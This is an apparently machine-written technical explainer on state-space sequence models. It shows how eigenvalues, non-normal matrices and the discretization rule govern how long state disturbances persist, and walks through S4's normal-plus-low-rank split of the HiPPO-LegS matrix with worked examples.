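# Diagonal-plus-low-rank state matrices and how long disturbances last in state-space models

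## State-space models and how long a disturbance lasts

A state-space model describes a system with a list of numbers called the state, a rule for updating the state as inputs arrive, and a rule for turning the state into an output. Control theorists and computational neuroscientists have long used such models. Since about 2021, a family of neural networks has used the same equations to process text, audio and other sequences. A transformer, the design behind most large language models, uses every earlier token (a word or part of a word) each time it processes a new token. A state-space model instead carries forward only its state, which has a fixed size, so any information about earlier inputs that affects later outputs must be in the state.

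A disturbance is a vector added to the state at a single step, for example by a researcher's edit or a rounding error. In the simplest models, linear algebra determines how many steps it continues to make a difference. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor (a complex eigenvalue represents rescaling combined with rotation). How long the disturbance lasts depends mostly on the eigenvalues of one matrix, but also on the angles between its eigenvectors, which people tend to forget.

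### The model in continuous time and in steps

Gu, Goel and Ré (2021), in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, introduced S4, the starting point for the models that follow. Its core is a pair of equations:

$$x'(t) = A\,x(t) + B\,u(t), \qquad y(t) = C\,x(t)$$

The input $u(t)$ is a single number at each moment, the state $x(t)$ holds $N$ numbers, and $y(t)$ is the output. The state matrix $A$ governs how the state changes by itself, $B$ governs how the input enters the state, and $C$ determines which combination of state entries reaches the output. The full equation also has a term $Du$, omitted here because it passes the input straight to the output without affecting the state. An S4 layer runs many such systems in parallel, one for each input channel. S4 initializes $A$ from the HiPPO-LegS matrix, which is designed to make the state store a compressed history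 of the input, and training then adjusts $A$.

Tokens arrive one at a time, so the model needs a version that moves in steps. The step size $\Delta$ is the amount of continuous time that one token or sample stands for, and the recurrence is

$$x_k = \bar A\,x_{k-1} + \bar B\,u_k, \qquad y_k = C\,x_k$$

where $\bar A$ is the transition matrix. There are two common recipes for it. S4 uses the bilinear rule:

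$$\bar A = \left(I - \tfrac{\Delta}{2}A\right)^{-1}\left(I + \tfrac{\Delta}{2}A\right), \qquad \bar B = \left(I - \tfrac{\Delta}{2}A\right)^{-1}\Delta B$$

The alternative is the zero-order hold, which treats the input as constant within each step and solves the equation exactly under that assumption:

$$\bar A = e^{\Delta A}, \qquad \bar B = (\Delta A)^{-1}\left(e^{\Delta A} - I\right)\Delta B$$

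Gu, Gupta and colleagues (2022) compared the two discretization methods in *On the Parameterization and Initialization of Diagonal State Space Models* and found little difference in how well the resulting models perform. In *State Space Models as Foundation Models*, Amo Alonso, Sieber and Zeilinger (2024) list two designs, the LRU and the RG-LRU, that need neither method because they work in discrete time from the start.

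*How to Train Your HiPPO* (Gu, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) points out that in both recipes $\Delta$ appears only in the products $\Delta A$ and $\Delta B$. A smaller step size is therefore equivalent to a slower system. Halving $\Delta$ makes every change in the state, including the fading of a disturbance, take twice as many tokens.

Both rules leave the eigenvectors of $A$ unchanged and change only its eigenvalues. An eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $A$ becomes $e^{\Delta\lambda}$ under the zero-order hold and $(1+\Delta\lambda/2)/(1-\Delta\lambda/2)$ under the bilinear rule. If $\lambda$ has a negative real part, both results have absolute value below 1, so their powers shrink toward zero. The two results are almost equal when $\Delta\lambda$ is small, but not for fast oscillations. With $\lambda = -\tfrac12 + 100i$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, the zero-order hold multiplies the size of that component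 by 0.951 at each step, and it falls to 37% in 20 steps. The bilinear rule multiplies it by 0.998, and the same fall takes about 520 steps. These figures are calculated from the two formulas, not measured on a trained model, but they show that estimating a persistence time from $A$ also requires knowing which rule the code uses.

### What happens to a disturbance

Run the model twice on the same inputs, and in the second run add a vector $\delta$ to the state at step 0. Call the states $x_k$ and $\tilde x_k$. Both runs add the same $\bar B u_k$ at every step, so the inputs cancel when one subtracts:

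$$\tilde x_k - x_k = \bar A\,(\tilde x_{k-1} - x_{k-1}) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \tilde x_k - x_k = \bar A^{k}\delta$$

The difference in the output is $C\bar A^k\delta$, which does not depend on the inputs or on the state that the disturbance was added to. The same $\delta$ therefore fades in the same way whether the input is a novel or a string of zeros.

An ordinary input is also a disturbance. In the S4 paper, Gu and colleagues unroll the recurrence, and an input $u_0$ contributes $C\bar A^k\bar B u_0$ to the output $k$ steps later. This is the formula above with $\delta = \bar B u_0$. The same matrix therefore determines how long both inputs and errors persist. A linear model with a fixed $A$ cannot retain inputs for thousands of steps while errors fade within a dozen, unless the errors point in directions that the inputs hardly affect.

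The derivation assumes that $\bar A$ is the same at every step and that both runs receive the same inputs. The first assumption fails in Mamba because the step size depends on the current token and speeds up or slows down the decay of each coordinate, as *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) describes. A product of different transition matrices then replaces $\bar A^k$. The second assumption holds for the layer in which the disturbance occurs as long as the text is given. It fails in the layers above, whose inputs come from the disturbed layer, and in every layer once the model generates text and takes its own output as input.

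### Time constants and half-lives

A mode is an eigenvector together with its eigenvalue. If a disturbance $\delta$ lies along an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $\lambda = -a + i\omega$, its size after time $t$ is $e^{-at}$ times the original. The real part sets the decay rate $a$, and the imaginary part $\omega$ only makes the disturbance oscillate as it decays. Under the bilinear rule, the decay rate depends on both parts, as shown above.

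The time constant is the time a mode takes to shrink to $1/e$, about 37%, of its initial size. For a mode with decay rate $a$, it is $1/a$ in continuous time, or $1/(a\Delta)$ steps of size $\Delta$. The half-life is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ times the time constant.

Consider a decay rate of $\tfrac12$, which gives a time constant of two units of continuous time. How many tokens is that? S4 draws its initial step sizes from the range 0.001 to 0.1, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and the answer varies a hundredfold across it:

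| Step size $\Delta$ | Factor per step | Half-life (steps) | Time constant (steps) | Steps to fall to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 1,386 | 2,000 | 9,210 |
| 0.01 | 0.9950 | 139 | 200 | 921 |
| 0.1 | 0.9512 | 14 | 20 | 92 |

In *How to Train Your HiPPO*, Gu and colleagues give $1/\Delta$ as the expected length of the dependencies that the model captures, which is 10 to 1,000 steps for the same range of $\Delta$. Their figure is for a system that weights the past by $e^{-t}$, a decay rate of 1. A rate of $\tfrac12$ doubles it, so it is consistent with the earlier figure.

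Control theorists describe the same thing using the unit circle, the set of complex numbers with absolute value 1. An informal lemma in the overview by Amo Alonso and colleagues ties long-range memory to having every eigenvalue of $\bar A$ inside the unit circle and very close to it. An eigenvalue with absolute value $1-\varepsilon$ gives a time constant of about $1/\varepsilon$ steps. However, a disturbance needs a component in only one slow mode to last.

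### How a disturbance splits, and what the output shows

Most disturbances do not lie along a single eigenvector. To split one up, put the eigenvectors $r_1, \dots, r_N$ of $\bar A$ into the columns of a matrix $R$ and invert it. The rows of $R^{-1}$ are the left eigenvectors $\ell_a^\top$, and the ordinary ones then go by the name of right eigenvectors. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) uses this decomposition on other recurrent networks, and it works for any matrix with a full set of eigenvectors. The amount of mode $a$ in the disturbance is the number $\ell_a^\top\delta$. Each mode then goes its own way:

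$$C\bar A^k\delta = \sum_a (C r_a)\;\bar\lambda_a^{\,k}\;(\ell_a^\top\delta)$$

Each mode's contribution to the output is a product of three factors. The left eigenvector determines how strongly the disturbance excites the mode, the eigenvalue $\bar\lambda_a$ determines how fast the mode shrinks, and $C r_a$ determines how much of the mode reaches the output.

If $C r_a = 0$, the mode doesn't affect the output, however slowly it decays. For example, suppose a diagonal $A$ has decay rates 0.01 and 1, the step size is 1, and $C$ reads only the fast coordinate. Ten steps after a disturbance adds 1 to both coordinates, the slow coordinate still retains 90% of its change, but the output differs by only 0.00005, so the disturbance seems to have gone if we look only at the output. This is harmless if $C$ is fixed and nothing else uses the state, because the hidden component never affects the output.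 In Mamba, however, $C$ depends on the current token, so a component that is hidden at one token can affect the output at the next.

Trained models show something similar. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) used a Jacobian lens, which uses average derivatives to translate a model's internal vectors into the words they make more likely. They applied it to Mamba-2's recurrent state and to its residual stream, the running representation of the current token that each layer adds to. The prompt asked about the northern border of the state where the Space Needle is. In one layer's recurrent state, the lens ranked "Seattle" first from the end of "Needle" to the last token. In the residual stream, the word dropped out of the top 100 in every layer while the model was processing "its northern border", then returned to first place at the end. Wang and Reid chose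 this example, and they also give one with the opposite result. In a question about the emerald birthstone, "May" became readable in the residual stream but never entered the recurrent state's top 100. A lens can also miss content that is present. Still, the Seattle example is a good reason not to judge what the recurrent state holds by its current output.

### Normal and non-normal matrices

Even if every mode shrinks, the disturbance may not, depending on the angles between the eigenvectors.

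A matrix is normal if it commutes with its conjugate transpose, $AA^* = A^*A$. Equivalently, and more usefully here, it has a full set of mutually perpendicular eigenvectors. Diagonal matrices are normal, and so are symmetric, skew-symmetric and orthogonal ones, among others. A matrix for which $AA^* \neq A^*A$ is non-normal. For a normal matrix with eigenvectors of length 1, Pythagoras applies:

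$$\|\bar A^k\delta\|^2 = \sum_a |\bar\lambda_a|^{2k}\,|r_a^*\delta|^2$$

Every term in the sum shrinks, so the total shrinks from the first step. The eigenvalues and the amount of each mode in $\delta$ determine the disturbance's size at every step. The eigenvalues alone determine the worst case. Let $\|\bar A^k\|$ be the largest factor by which $k$ steps can stretch any disturbance, and let $\rho$ be the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues. For a normal matrix, $\|\bar A^k\| = \rho^k$, as Kostić, Cvetković and Cvetković (2026) note in their review of the theory in *Scalable Pseudospectral Analysis via Low-Rank Approximations of Dynamical Systems*.

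For a non-normal matrix Pythagoras fails, because the modes overlap. Two nearly parallel eigenvectors can carry large components that almost cancel, so that a small disturbance is really the difference of two big ones. When one of the two decays faster, the cancellation ends and the other comes into view. Here is a matrix that does it:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -\tfrac12 & 5 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

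The eigenvalues are $-\tfrac12$ and $-1$, and both mean decay. The eigenvectors are $(1, 0)$ and $(10, -1)$, less than six degrees apart. The disturbance has length 1, but it is ten times the first eigenvector minus the second, a difference of two vectors of length about 10. As time passes it becomes

$$e^{At}\delta = \begin{pmatrix} 10\,(e^{-t/2} - e^{-t}) \\ e^{-t} \end{pmatrix}$$

The disturbance's length grows to about 2.5 at $t \approx 1.4$ and returns to 1 only at $t \approx 4.4$. With the zero-order hold at $\Delta = 0.1$, it peaks after 14 steps and returns to its starting size after 44. At $\Delta = 0.001$, the return takes about 4,400 steps. If the matrix were diagonal with the same eigenvalues, every disturbance would have shrunk to at most 11% of its starting size by $t \approx 4.4$. The decay eventually settles to the rate $\tfrac12$, as expected from the eigenvalues, but the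 length is then ten times what it would be if it had decayed at that rate from the start. At $\Delta = 0.1$, it therefore takes 138 steps to fall to 1%, compared with the 92 in the table.

With a 1 in place of the 5, no disturbance ever grows, although the initial decay can be as slow as 0.19 per unit of time instead of 0.5. The fastest possible growth rate at the first instant is the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part $(A + A^*)/2$, which Caravelli (2025), in *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems*, calls the numerical abscissa. It is $+1.76$ for the matrix above and $-0.19$ for the version with a 1. For a normal matrix, it equals the largest real part among the eigenvalues, so no disturbance can grow, even initially, if all the eigenvalues have negative real parts.

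How high the peak can go is harder. The standard tool is the Kreiss constant,

$$\kappa(\bar A) = \sup_{|z|>1}\,(|z|-1)\,\|(zI-\bar A)^{-1}\|$$

which measures how far outside the unit circle a small change to the matrix could push an eigenvalue, relative to the size of the change. The largest value that $\|\bar A^k\|$ ever reaches lies between $\kappa$ and $eN\kappa$. With a state of 64 numbers those two bounds are a factor of 174 apart, so for a matrix of that size one does better to compute the powers and look.

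*Time-stepping and Krylov methods for large-scale instability problems* (2018) describes a fluid flow in which the energy of a disturbance first grows by a factor of 300 (its amplitude by about 17), even though every eigenvalue indicates decay. Such growth can be useful in recurrent networks. According to *Improved memory in recurrent neural networks with sequential non-normal dynamics* (2019), certain non-normal networks of $N$ units amplify a signal for a time proportional to $N$ before it dies out. Their total memory for past inputs in the presence of noise also grows in proportion to $N$, but it stays at 1 for two normal networks, one built on the identity matrix and the other on a random orthogonal matrix. These results are relevant to state-space models because Gu and colleagues describe S4's starting matrix as highly non-normal.

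The growth of the state depends on the coordinates used to measure its size, but the growth of the output does not. Changing the coordinates of the state by an invertible matrix $V$ turns $(A, B, C)$ into $(V^{-1}AV, V^{-1}B, CV)$ and leaves the map from inputs to outputs unchanged, a fact the S4 paper relies on. Almost any $A$ becomes diagonal in suitable coordinates, and diagonal matrices are normal, so the growth of the state is in a sense an artefact. Let $C = (1, 0)$ in the example, so that the output difference is $10(e^{-t/2} - e^{-t})$, which rises from 0 to 2.5 and then falls. In the eigenvector coordinates, the disturbance is $(10, -1)$ and both entries shrink from the start, but $C$ becomes $(1, 10)$, so the output difference is the same. The interference now occurs in the readout instead of the state. The effect of a disturbance on a diagonal model's output can therefore also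 grow before it decays.

### Why this matters for editing hidden states

Researchers often study what a network's internal vectors do by changing one and observing the result. This practice developed around transformers. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of such methods, recurrent models raise the question of how to trace causal effects across state updates, which earlier work on transformers did not address.

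Activation patching is a typical experiment, and Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) applied it to Mamba in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*. They ran the model on a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport and stored the internal vectors. They then ran it again with Pelé in place of Jordan, inserting one stored vector to see how far the answer moved towards basketball. The patch can alter everything computed after it. In a transformer, attention gives any later token direct access to the patched position. Mamba has no attention, so within a layer the patch can reach a distant token only through the recurrent state, where it fades like any other disturbance.

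The decay rate thus limits how long an edit lasts, and making the edit stronger helps little. Suppose an edit excites a mode with decay rate $\tfrac12$ at $\Delta = 0.1$. After 1,000 tokens, about $2 \times 10^{-22}$ of its original size remains. Doubling the edit extends its effect by one half-life, which is 14 tokens. In a channel with $\Delta = 0.001$, the same edit keeps 61% of its size over the same distance. If an experimenter patches the fast channel and sees no effect a page later, the result reflects the channel's time constant and gives very little evidence about whether the model uses the information.

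Behaviour does seem to depend on the slow channels. Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, multiplied each channel's transitions over a whole context to find which channels of Falcon Mamba 7B retain the most. Zeroing the transitions of those channels at the first item of a list sharply reduced the model's recall of that item, but doing the same to randomly chosen channels had little effect.

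Published experiments that edit the state give limited evidence of how long a disturbance lasts. Wang and Reid let their edits carry forward inside the recurrence, but they apply them at every position of the prompt, so the results do not show how long a single edit would last. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) added a vector to the state of RWKV-v5, another recurrent language model, only once, at the last token before the reply. Steering through the residual stream, by contrast, means adding the vector again at every token. They built the vector from the contrast between an instruction to use French and one to write in English, and the edited model told its story about a dog in French. A very slow mode may explain this, but after the first few French words the model had French in its input, and that alone could have kept it writing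 in French after the original disturbance had faded. Giving the edited and unedited models the same fixed text would separate the two explanations.

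## The HiPPO matrix and why S4 split it in two

S4's starting matrix comes from *HiPPO* (Gu, Dao and colleagues, 2020), which treated memory in recurrent networks as an approximation problem. At each time $t$, the state consists of the $N$ coefficients of the polynomial of degree below $N$ that best fits the whole input up to $t$. Differentiating these coefficients with respect to time gives a linear equation that involves only the coefficients and the newest input, so the state can be updated without refitting the polynomial at every step, which would be slow. That equation is a state-space model, and the derivation gives its $A$ and $B$.

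What counts as the best fit depends on how much weight each part of the past gets. HiPPO-LegS, the version S4 adopted, weights everything since the start equally. The natural coefficients are then those of the Legendre polynomials, a classical family whose members are orthogonal over an interval, and they obey

$$x'(t) = \tfrac{1}{t}A\,x(t) + \tfrac{1}{t}B\,u(t)$$

In one test, HiPPO-LegS compressed a random signal of a million steps into a state of 256 numbers, from which researchers could reconstruct the signal accurately. An LSTM, the standard recurrent network at the time, failed at only a thousand steps.

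The factor $1/t$ slows the system down as the history grows, so a disturbance takes longer to fade the later it enters. If it enters at time $s$ along a mode with eigenvalue $-1$, a fraction $s/t$ of it remains at time $t$. Such a disturbance from step 1,000 falls to half its original size by step 2,000 and to a tenth by step 10,000. The same factor makes the system's behavior independent of the sampling rate. When Gu and colleagues trained models to recognize characters from pen strokes sampled at 100 Hz and tested them at 200 Hz, HiPPO-LegS got 88.8% right and no other model reached 45%.

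S4 kept the HiPPO matrix but dropped the $1/t$ factor. The resulting constant $A$ lets a layer process a whole sequence in parallel, but in 2021 nobody had a mathematical reason why the matrix should still work. *How to Train Your HiPPO* (Gu et al., 2022) gave one. It showed that the fixed system still stores Legendre coefficients of the input history, but on a warped time axis, where an input of age $s$ has weight $e^{-s}$ and the polynomials take $e^{-s}$ as their argument. *Revisiting SSM (III)* (苏, 2024) reaches the same conclusion by substituting $\tau = \ln t$, which removes the $1/t$ and turns equal weights into exponential ones. Older inputs therefore fade exponentially in S4, which 苏 does not consider purely a loss, because a fixed-size state that weights an ever longer history equally has to blur all of it.

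The best-known evidence for the HiPPO matrix comes from sequential MNIST, a task in which a model reads an image of a handwritten digit pixel by pixel and then names the digit. In the S4 paper, Gu and colleagues report that replacing a random $A$ with the HiPPO matrix raised accuracy on this task from 60% to 98%. The experiment comes from Gu, Johnson and colleagues (2021), *Combining Recurrent, Convolutional, and Continuous-time Models with Linear State-Space Layers*, which introduced S4's predecessor, the LSSL. That paper reports 62% for random matrices, but on permuted MNIST, where the pixels arrive in a fixed scrambled order. The HiPPO versions scored 98.6% and 98.8% on that task and 99.5% on the unscrambled one. The 60% and 98% look like rounded figures for the permuted task. The gap is more than 35 points with either paper's figures.

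A HiPPO state is interpretable as long as $A$ and $B$ keep their derived values. S4 trains these matrices, so a trained S4 state is no longer a list of Legendre coefficients. *HiPPO Zoo* (2026) therefore returns to explicit polynomial memories, which let people inspect what a state-space model stores.

### The matrix and its eigenvalues

With rows $n$ and columns $k$ numbered from 0 to $N-1$, the HiPPO-LegS matrix is

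$$A_{nk} = -\begin{cases}\sqrt{(2n+1)(2k+1)} & n > k\\ n+1 & n = k\\ 0 & n < k\end{cases}$$

and $B_n = \sqrt{2n+1}$. For $N = 4$:

$$A = -\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ \sqrt3 & 2 & 0 & 0\\ \sqrt5 & \sqrt{15} & 3 & 0\\ \sqrt7 & \sqrt{21} & \sqrt{35} & 4\end{pmatrix}$$

The HiPPO paper prints the same matrix with positive entries and puts the minus sign in the differential equation instead.

Everything above the diagonal is zero, so the eigenvalues are the diagonal entries, $-1, -2, \dots, -N$. The warped polynomials give matching decay rates. State entry $n$ responds to a single input pulse with $e^{-s}$ times a polynomial of degree $n$ in $e^{-s}$, which expands to a mixture of $e^{-s}, e^{-2s}, \dots, e^{-(n+1)s}$.

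No mode oscillates, and all decay at a rate of at least 1. With $N = 64$ and a step size of 0.01, the time constants range from about 1.5 to 100 steps. At a step size of 0.1, the bilinear rule multiplies the fastest mode by $-0.52$ at each step, whereas the exact solution would multiply it by 0.002. The discrete model therefore has an alternating component that the continuous one lacks.

### Why S4 could not diagonalize it

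To train a layer on a sequence of length $L$, S4 needs the convolution kernel, which consists of the numbers $C\bar A^k\bar B$ for every lag $k$ from 0 to $L-1$. The fast Fourier transform (FFT) then uses the kernel to compute all the outputs at once. The LSSL computed the kernel by repeatedly multiplying by $\bar A$, which takes on the order of $N^2L$ operations and requires storing on the order of $NL$ numbers.

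A diagonal matrix would make this easy, because its powers are just the powers of $N$ separate numbers. The HiPPO matrix has $N$ different eigenvalues, so a diagonal form exists. The trouble is the matrix of eigenvectors that leads to it. Up to signs and a rescaling of the coordinates, Gu and colleagues prove that its entries are

$$V_{ij} = \binom{i+j}{i-j}, \qquad V_{3i,\,i} = \binom{4i}{2i} \approx 2^{4i}$$

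so they reach about $2^{4N/3}$. For $N = 64$, the entry in row 63 and column 21 is $\binom{84}{42}$, or $1.7\times10^{24}$. Double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits. When terms of size $10^{24}$ have to cancel to leave an answer of ordinary size, nothing of the answer survives.

Shrinking the long eigenvectors would only move the problem, because the spread lies inside a single vector. Column 21, for example, also contains a 1 on the diagonal. 苏 computes an eigenvector directly and finds that its components grow by the same factor, about $2^{4N/3}$. The cause is the overlap between eigenvectors, which the two-by-two example in the previous section showed on a small scale.

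The LSSL paper proposed a faster method that avoids eigenvectors but computes the coefficients of the characteristic polynomial of $\bar A$ as an intermediate step. For small step sizes, $\bar A$ is close to the identity, whose characteristic polynomial is $(1-x)^N$. At $N = 64$, its largest coefficient is $1.8\times10^{18}$. A later version of the paper acknowledges that the method is unusable on real hardware.

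### A normal matrix plus a rank-one matrix

S4 gets around this by changing the matrix before diagonalizing it. Let $P_n = \sqrt{n+\tfrac12}$, and add $PP^\top$ to $A$. The entries of $PP^\top$ are $\tfrac12\sqrt{(2n+1)(2k+1)}$, which is half the size of the entries of $A$ below the diagonal. Adding them gives

$$(A + PP^\top)_{nk} = \begin{cases}-\tfrac12\sqrt{(2n+1)(2k+1)} & n > k\\ -\tfrac12 & n = k\\ +\tfrac12\sqrt{(2n+1)(2k+1)} & n < k\end{cases}$$

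Apart from the $-\tfrac12$ on the diagonal, each entry is now the negative of its mirror image. The sum is therefore $-\tfrac12 I + S$ with $S$ skew-symmetric. Its eigenvalues all have the form $-\tfrac12 + i\omega$. Such a matrix is normal, so the matrix $V$ that diagonalizes it can be unitary, meaning that it preserves lengths. Changing coordinates with it costs no precision. Undoing the addition then gives

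$$A = V\left(\Lambda - pp^*\right)V^*, \qquad p = V^*P$$

where $\Lambda$ is the diagonal matrix of the eigenvalues $-\tfrac12 + i\omega$. The HiPPO matrix is thus normal plus low-rank, and in the new coordinates it is diagonal plus low-rank.

Theorem 1 of the S4 paper shows that every HiPPO matrix from the 2020 paper equals $V\Lambda V^* - PQ^\top$, with $V$ unitary and $PQ^\top$ of rank 1 or 2. For HiPPO-LegS, the rank is 1. S4 starts from this form and trains $\Lambda$, $P$, $Q$, $B$ and $C$, five vectors of length $N$. This restricts the model's state matrix, but the HiPPO matrices already satisfy the restriction, as Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Technologies on Effectiveness and Efficiency*.

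The normalization of $P$ follows *On the Parameterization and Initialization of Diagonal State Space Models*, where Gu and colleagues introduced S4D, a diagonal successor of S4. Printed versions of $A + PP^\top$ differ in their signs, so it is safer to compute the sum directly. The appendix of the S4 paper has $+\tfrac12 I$ where the sum gives $-\tfrac12 I$. The S4D paper prints a minus sign on the entries above the diagonal, which would make the matrix symmetric and all its eigenvalues real.

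### From powers to a sum of fractions

S4 replaces the matrix powers with inverses, which are easier to compute when the matrix is split. The split does not directly help with powers, because each multiplication mixes the diagonal and low-rank parts further.

It begins by treating the kernel entries as the coefficients of a polynomial in $z$, their generating function:

$$\hat K(z) = \sum_{j=0}^{L-1} C\bar A^j\bar B\,z^j = C\left(I - \bar A^L z^L\right)\left(I - \bar A z\right)^{-1}\bar B$$

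This is a geometric series, so one inverse replaces all the powers except $\bar A^L$. S4 evaluates the function at the $L$ complex numbers for which $z^L = 1$. At all of these points, the inverse is multiplied on the left by the same vector, $\tilde C = C(I - \bar A^L)$. The model learns $\tilde C$ instead of $C$, so it doesn't have to compute $\bar A^L$ during training. The $L$ values are the discrete Fourier transform of the kernel, and an inverse FFT recovers the kernel from them in about $L\log L$ operations.

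Inserting the bilinear rule for $\bar A$ and $\bar B$ brings back the original state matrix:

$$\hat K(z) = \frac{2}{1+z}\,\tilde C\left(g(z)I - A\right)^{-1}B, \qquad g(z) = \frac{2}{\Delta}\cdot\frac{1-z}{1+z}$$

In the coordinates where $A = \Lambda - PQ^*$, the Woodbury identity applies. This is a standard formula for how an inverse changes after a low-rank change to the matrix. With $R = (g(z)I - \Lambda)^{-1}$, it gives

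$$\left(g(z)I - \Lambda + PQ^*\right)^{-1} = R - RP\left(1 + Q^*RP\right)^{-1}Q^*R$$

$R$ is diagonal, and the middle bracket is a single number when the rank is 1. This leaves four products, $\tilde CRB$, $\tilde CRP$, $Q^*RB$ and $Q^*RP$. Each is a sum of $N$ fractions $a_j/(g(z)-\lambda_j)$, where $\lambda_j$ is the $j$-th entry of $\Lambda$.

Evaluating such a sum at $L$ points means multiplying by a Cauchy matrix, whose entries are $1/(g(z_i)-\lambda_j)$. With fast, stable methods from numerical analysis, the total number of operations grows like $N + L$, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with $N^2L$ for repeated multiplication. S4's first implementation instead summed the fractions directly, which takes $NL$ operations, because no fast version existed for graphics processors. It saved memory by never storing the whole Cauchy matrix.

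Gu and colleagues timed one training step of a single layer with 512 features. The LSSL took 141 milliseconds and used 13,140 megabytes of memory, while S4 took under 5 milliseconds and used 34 megabytes. Part of the gap comes from S4's smaller state, which they made a quarter the size of the LSSL's to match the number of parameters. When the model generates output one step at a time, it uses the recurrence instead. $\bar A$ is a product of two diagonal-plus-low-rank matrices, so each step takes on the order of $N$ operations.

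### What S4 achieved on long sequences

The Long Range Arena is a set of six classification tasks with sequences of 1,000 to 16,000 steps. In the hardest, Path-X, the model reads an image of 128 by 128 pixels as a sequence of 16,384 steps and has to decide whether a path connects two markers. Before S4, no model had done better than guessing on this task. The table gives accuracies in percent, with the original S4 paper's results beside the improved ones the researchers added in 2022.

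| Task | Transformer | S4, original | S4, updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 36.4 | 58.4 | 59.6 |
| Text | 64.3 | 76.0 | 86.8 |
| Retrieval | 57.5 | 87.1 | 90.9 |
| Image | 42.4 | 87.3 | 88.7 |
| Pathfinder | 71.4 | 86.1 | 94.2 |
| Path-X | no better than chance (50) | 88.1 | 96.4 |
| Average | 53.7 | 80.5 | 86.1 |

On Path-X, some filters in the last layer of the trained model spanned all 16,384 pixels. The starting matrix alone does not explain this. With a decay rate of 1 and a step size of 0.001, the lower end of S4's usual range, less than one ten-millionth of a disturbance remains after 16,384 steps. Filters that long need smaller step sizes or slower-decaying modes.

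S4's accuracy came from the particular values in the HiPPO matrix, while the diagonal-plus-low-rank form reduced the computation needed to use it. The S4 paper tested this with small models that read CIFAR-10 photographs pixel by pixel. When Gu and colleagues trained $A$ without structural constraints, every initialization reached perfect accuracy on the training images, but accuracy on new images differed by more than 15 points, and HiPPO did best. Random matrices of the normal-plus-low-rank form also did poorly.

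### The case N = 2

With two state entries one can follow the split by hand. The matrices are

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}-1 & 0\\ -\sqrt3 & -2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \begin{pmatrix}\sqrt{0.5}\\ \sqrt{1.5}\end{pmatrix}, \qquad PP^\top = \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0.866\\ 0.866 & 1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

and their sum is

$$A + PP^\top = \begin{pmatrix}-0.5 & 0.866\\ -0.866 & -0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

which has the form $-\tfrac12 I + S$, as it should. Its eigenvalues are $-0.5 \pm 0.866i$. If this were the whole state matrix, every disturbance would spiral inward at a decay rate of ½ and go round once every 7.3 units of time.

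The eigenvectors are $(1, i)/\sqrt2$ and $(1, -i)/\sqrt2$. In these coordinates $P$ becomes $p = (0.5 - 0.866i,\; 0.5 + 0.866i)$, and the matrix that S4 works with is

$$\Lambda - pp^* = \begin{pmatrix}-1.5 + 0.866i & 0.5 + 0.866i\\ 0.5 - 0.866i & -1.5 - 0.866i\end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal entries sum to $-3$ and the determinant is 2, so the eigenvalues solve $\mu^2 + 3\mu + 2 = 0$. They are $-1$ and $-2$, the same as those of the original $A$. Both are real, so the state no longer spirals.

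Multiplying the rank-one term by a factor $c$ gives the eigenvalues $-\tfrac12 - c \pm \sqrt{c^2 - \tfrac34}$. As $c$ grows from 0, both eigenvalues move left and their imaginary parts shrink, which slows the oscillation. They meet at $-1.37$ when $c \approx 0.87$, then separate along the real axis and reach $-1$ and $-2$ at $c = 1$.

The entries of $\Lambda$ are therefore not the decay rates of the model. They are easy to misread that way because S4 stores $\Lambda$ as a separate parameter and each entry looks like an eigenvalue with a decay rate and a frequency. With a step size of 0.1, applying the bilinear rule to $\Lambda$ alone would give a mode that keeps 95.1% of a disturbance at each step and 37% after 20 steps. The actual modes keep 90.5% and 81.8% per step, and even the slower one is down to 14% after 20 steps. The error grows with $N$, because the entries of $\Lambda$ in the starting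 matrix have real part $-\tfrac12$ for every $N$, while the true decay rates range from 1 to $N$. These figures are calculated from the published starting matrix. Finding the decay rates of a trained model requires assembling $\Lambda - PQ^*$ from the saved parameters and computing its eigenvalues.

### An equation for the eigenvalues

A single equation links the entries of $\Lambda$ to the eigenvalues of the full matrix. Suppose $v$ is an eigenvector of $\Lambda - pq^*$ with eigenvalue $\mu$. Then

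$$(\Lambda - \mu I)\,v = p\,(q^*v)$$

and, as long as $\mu$ differs from every $\lambda_j$, entry $j$ of the eigenvector is $v_j = p_j\,(q^*v)/(\lambda_j - \mu)$. Multiplying each entry by $\bar q_j$ and adding them up gives $q^*v$ on both sides. It cannot be zero, since $v$ would then be zero too, so it cancels:

$$1 = \sum_{j} \frac{p_j\,\bar q_j}{\lambda_j - \mu}$$

The same condition is implicit in S4's algorithm. The Woodbury factor $1 + Q^*RP$ is zero exactly when $g(z)$ solves this equation. Then $g(z)$ is an eigenvalue of $A$, so $g(z)I - A$ has no inverse.

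In the two-dimensional example $q = p$, and both products $p_j\bar p_j$ equal 1. At $\mu = -1$ the sum is

$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.866i} + \frac{1}{0.5 - 0.866i} = \frac{2 \times 0.5}{0.25 + 0.75} = 1$$

and at $\mu = -2$ it is

$$\frac{1}{1.5 + 0.866i} + \frac{1}{1.5 - 0.866i} = \frac{2 \times 1.5}{2.25 + 0.75} = 1$$

Every $\lambda_j$ appears in the equation for every $\mu$, so changing one entry of $\Lambda$ during training generally changes all the model's decay rates. Changing one entry of $p$ or $q$ generally does too. The exception is an entry for which $p_j$ or $q_j$ is zero, because the low-rank term then leaves $\lambda_j$ as an eigenvalue of the full matrix.

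### Where the damping comes from

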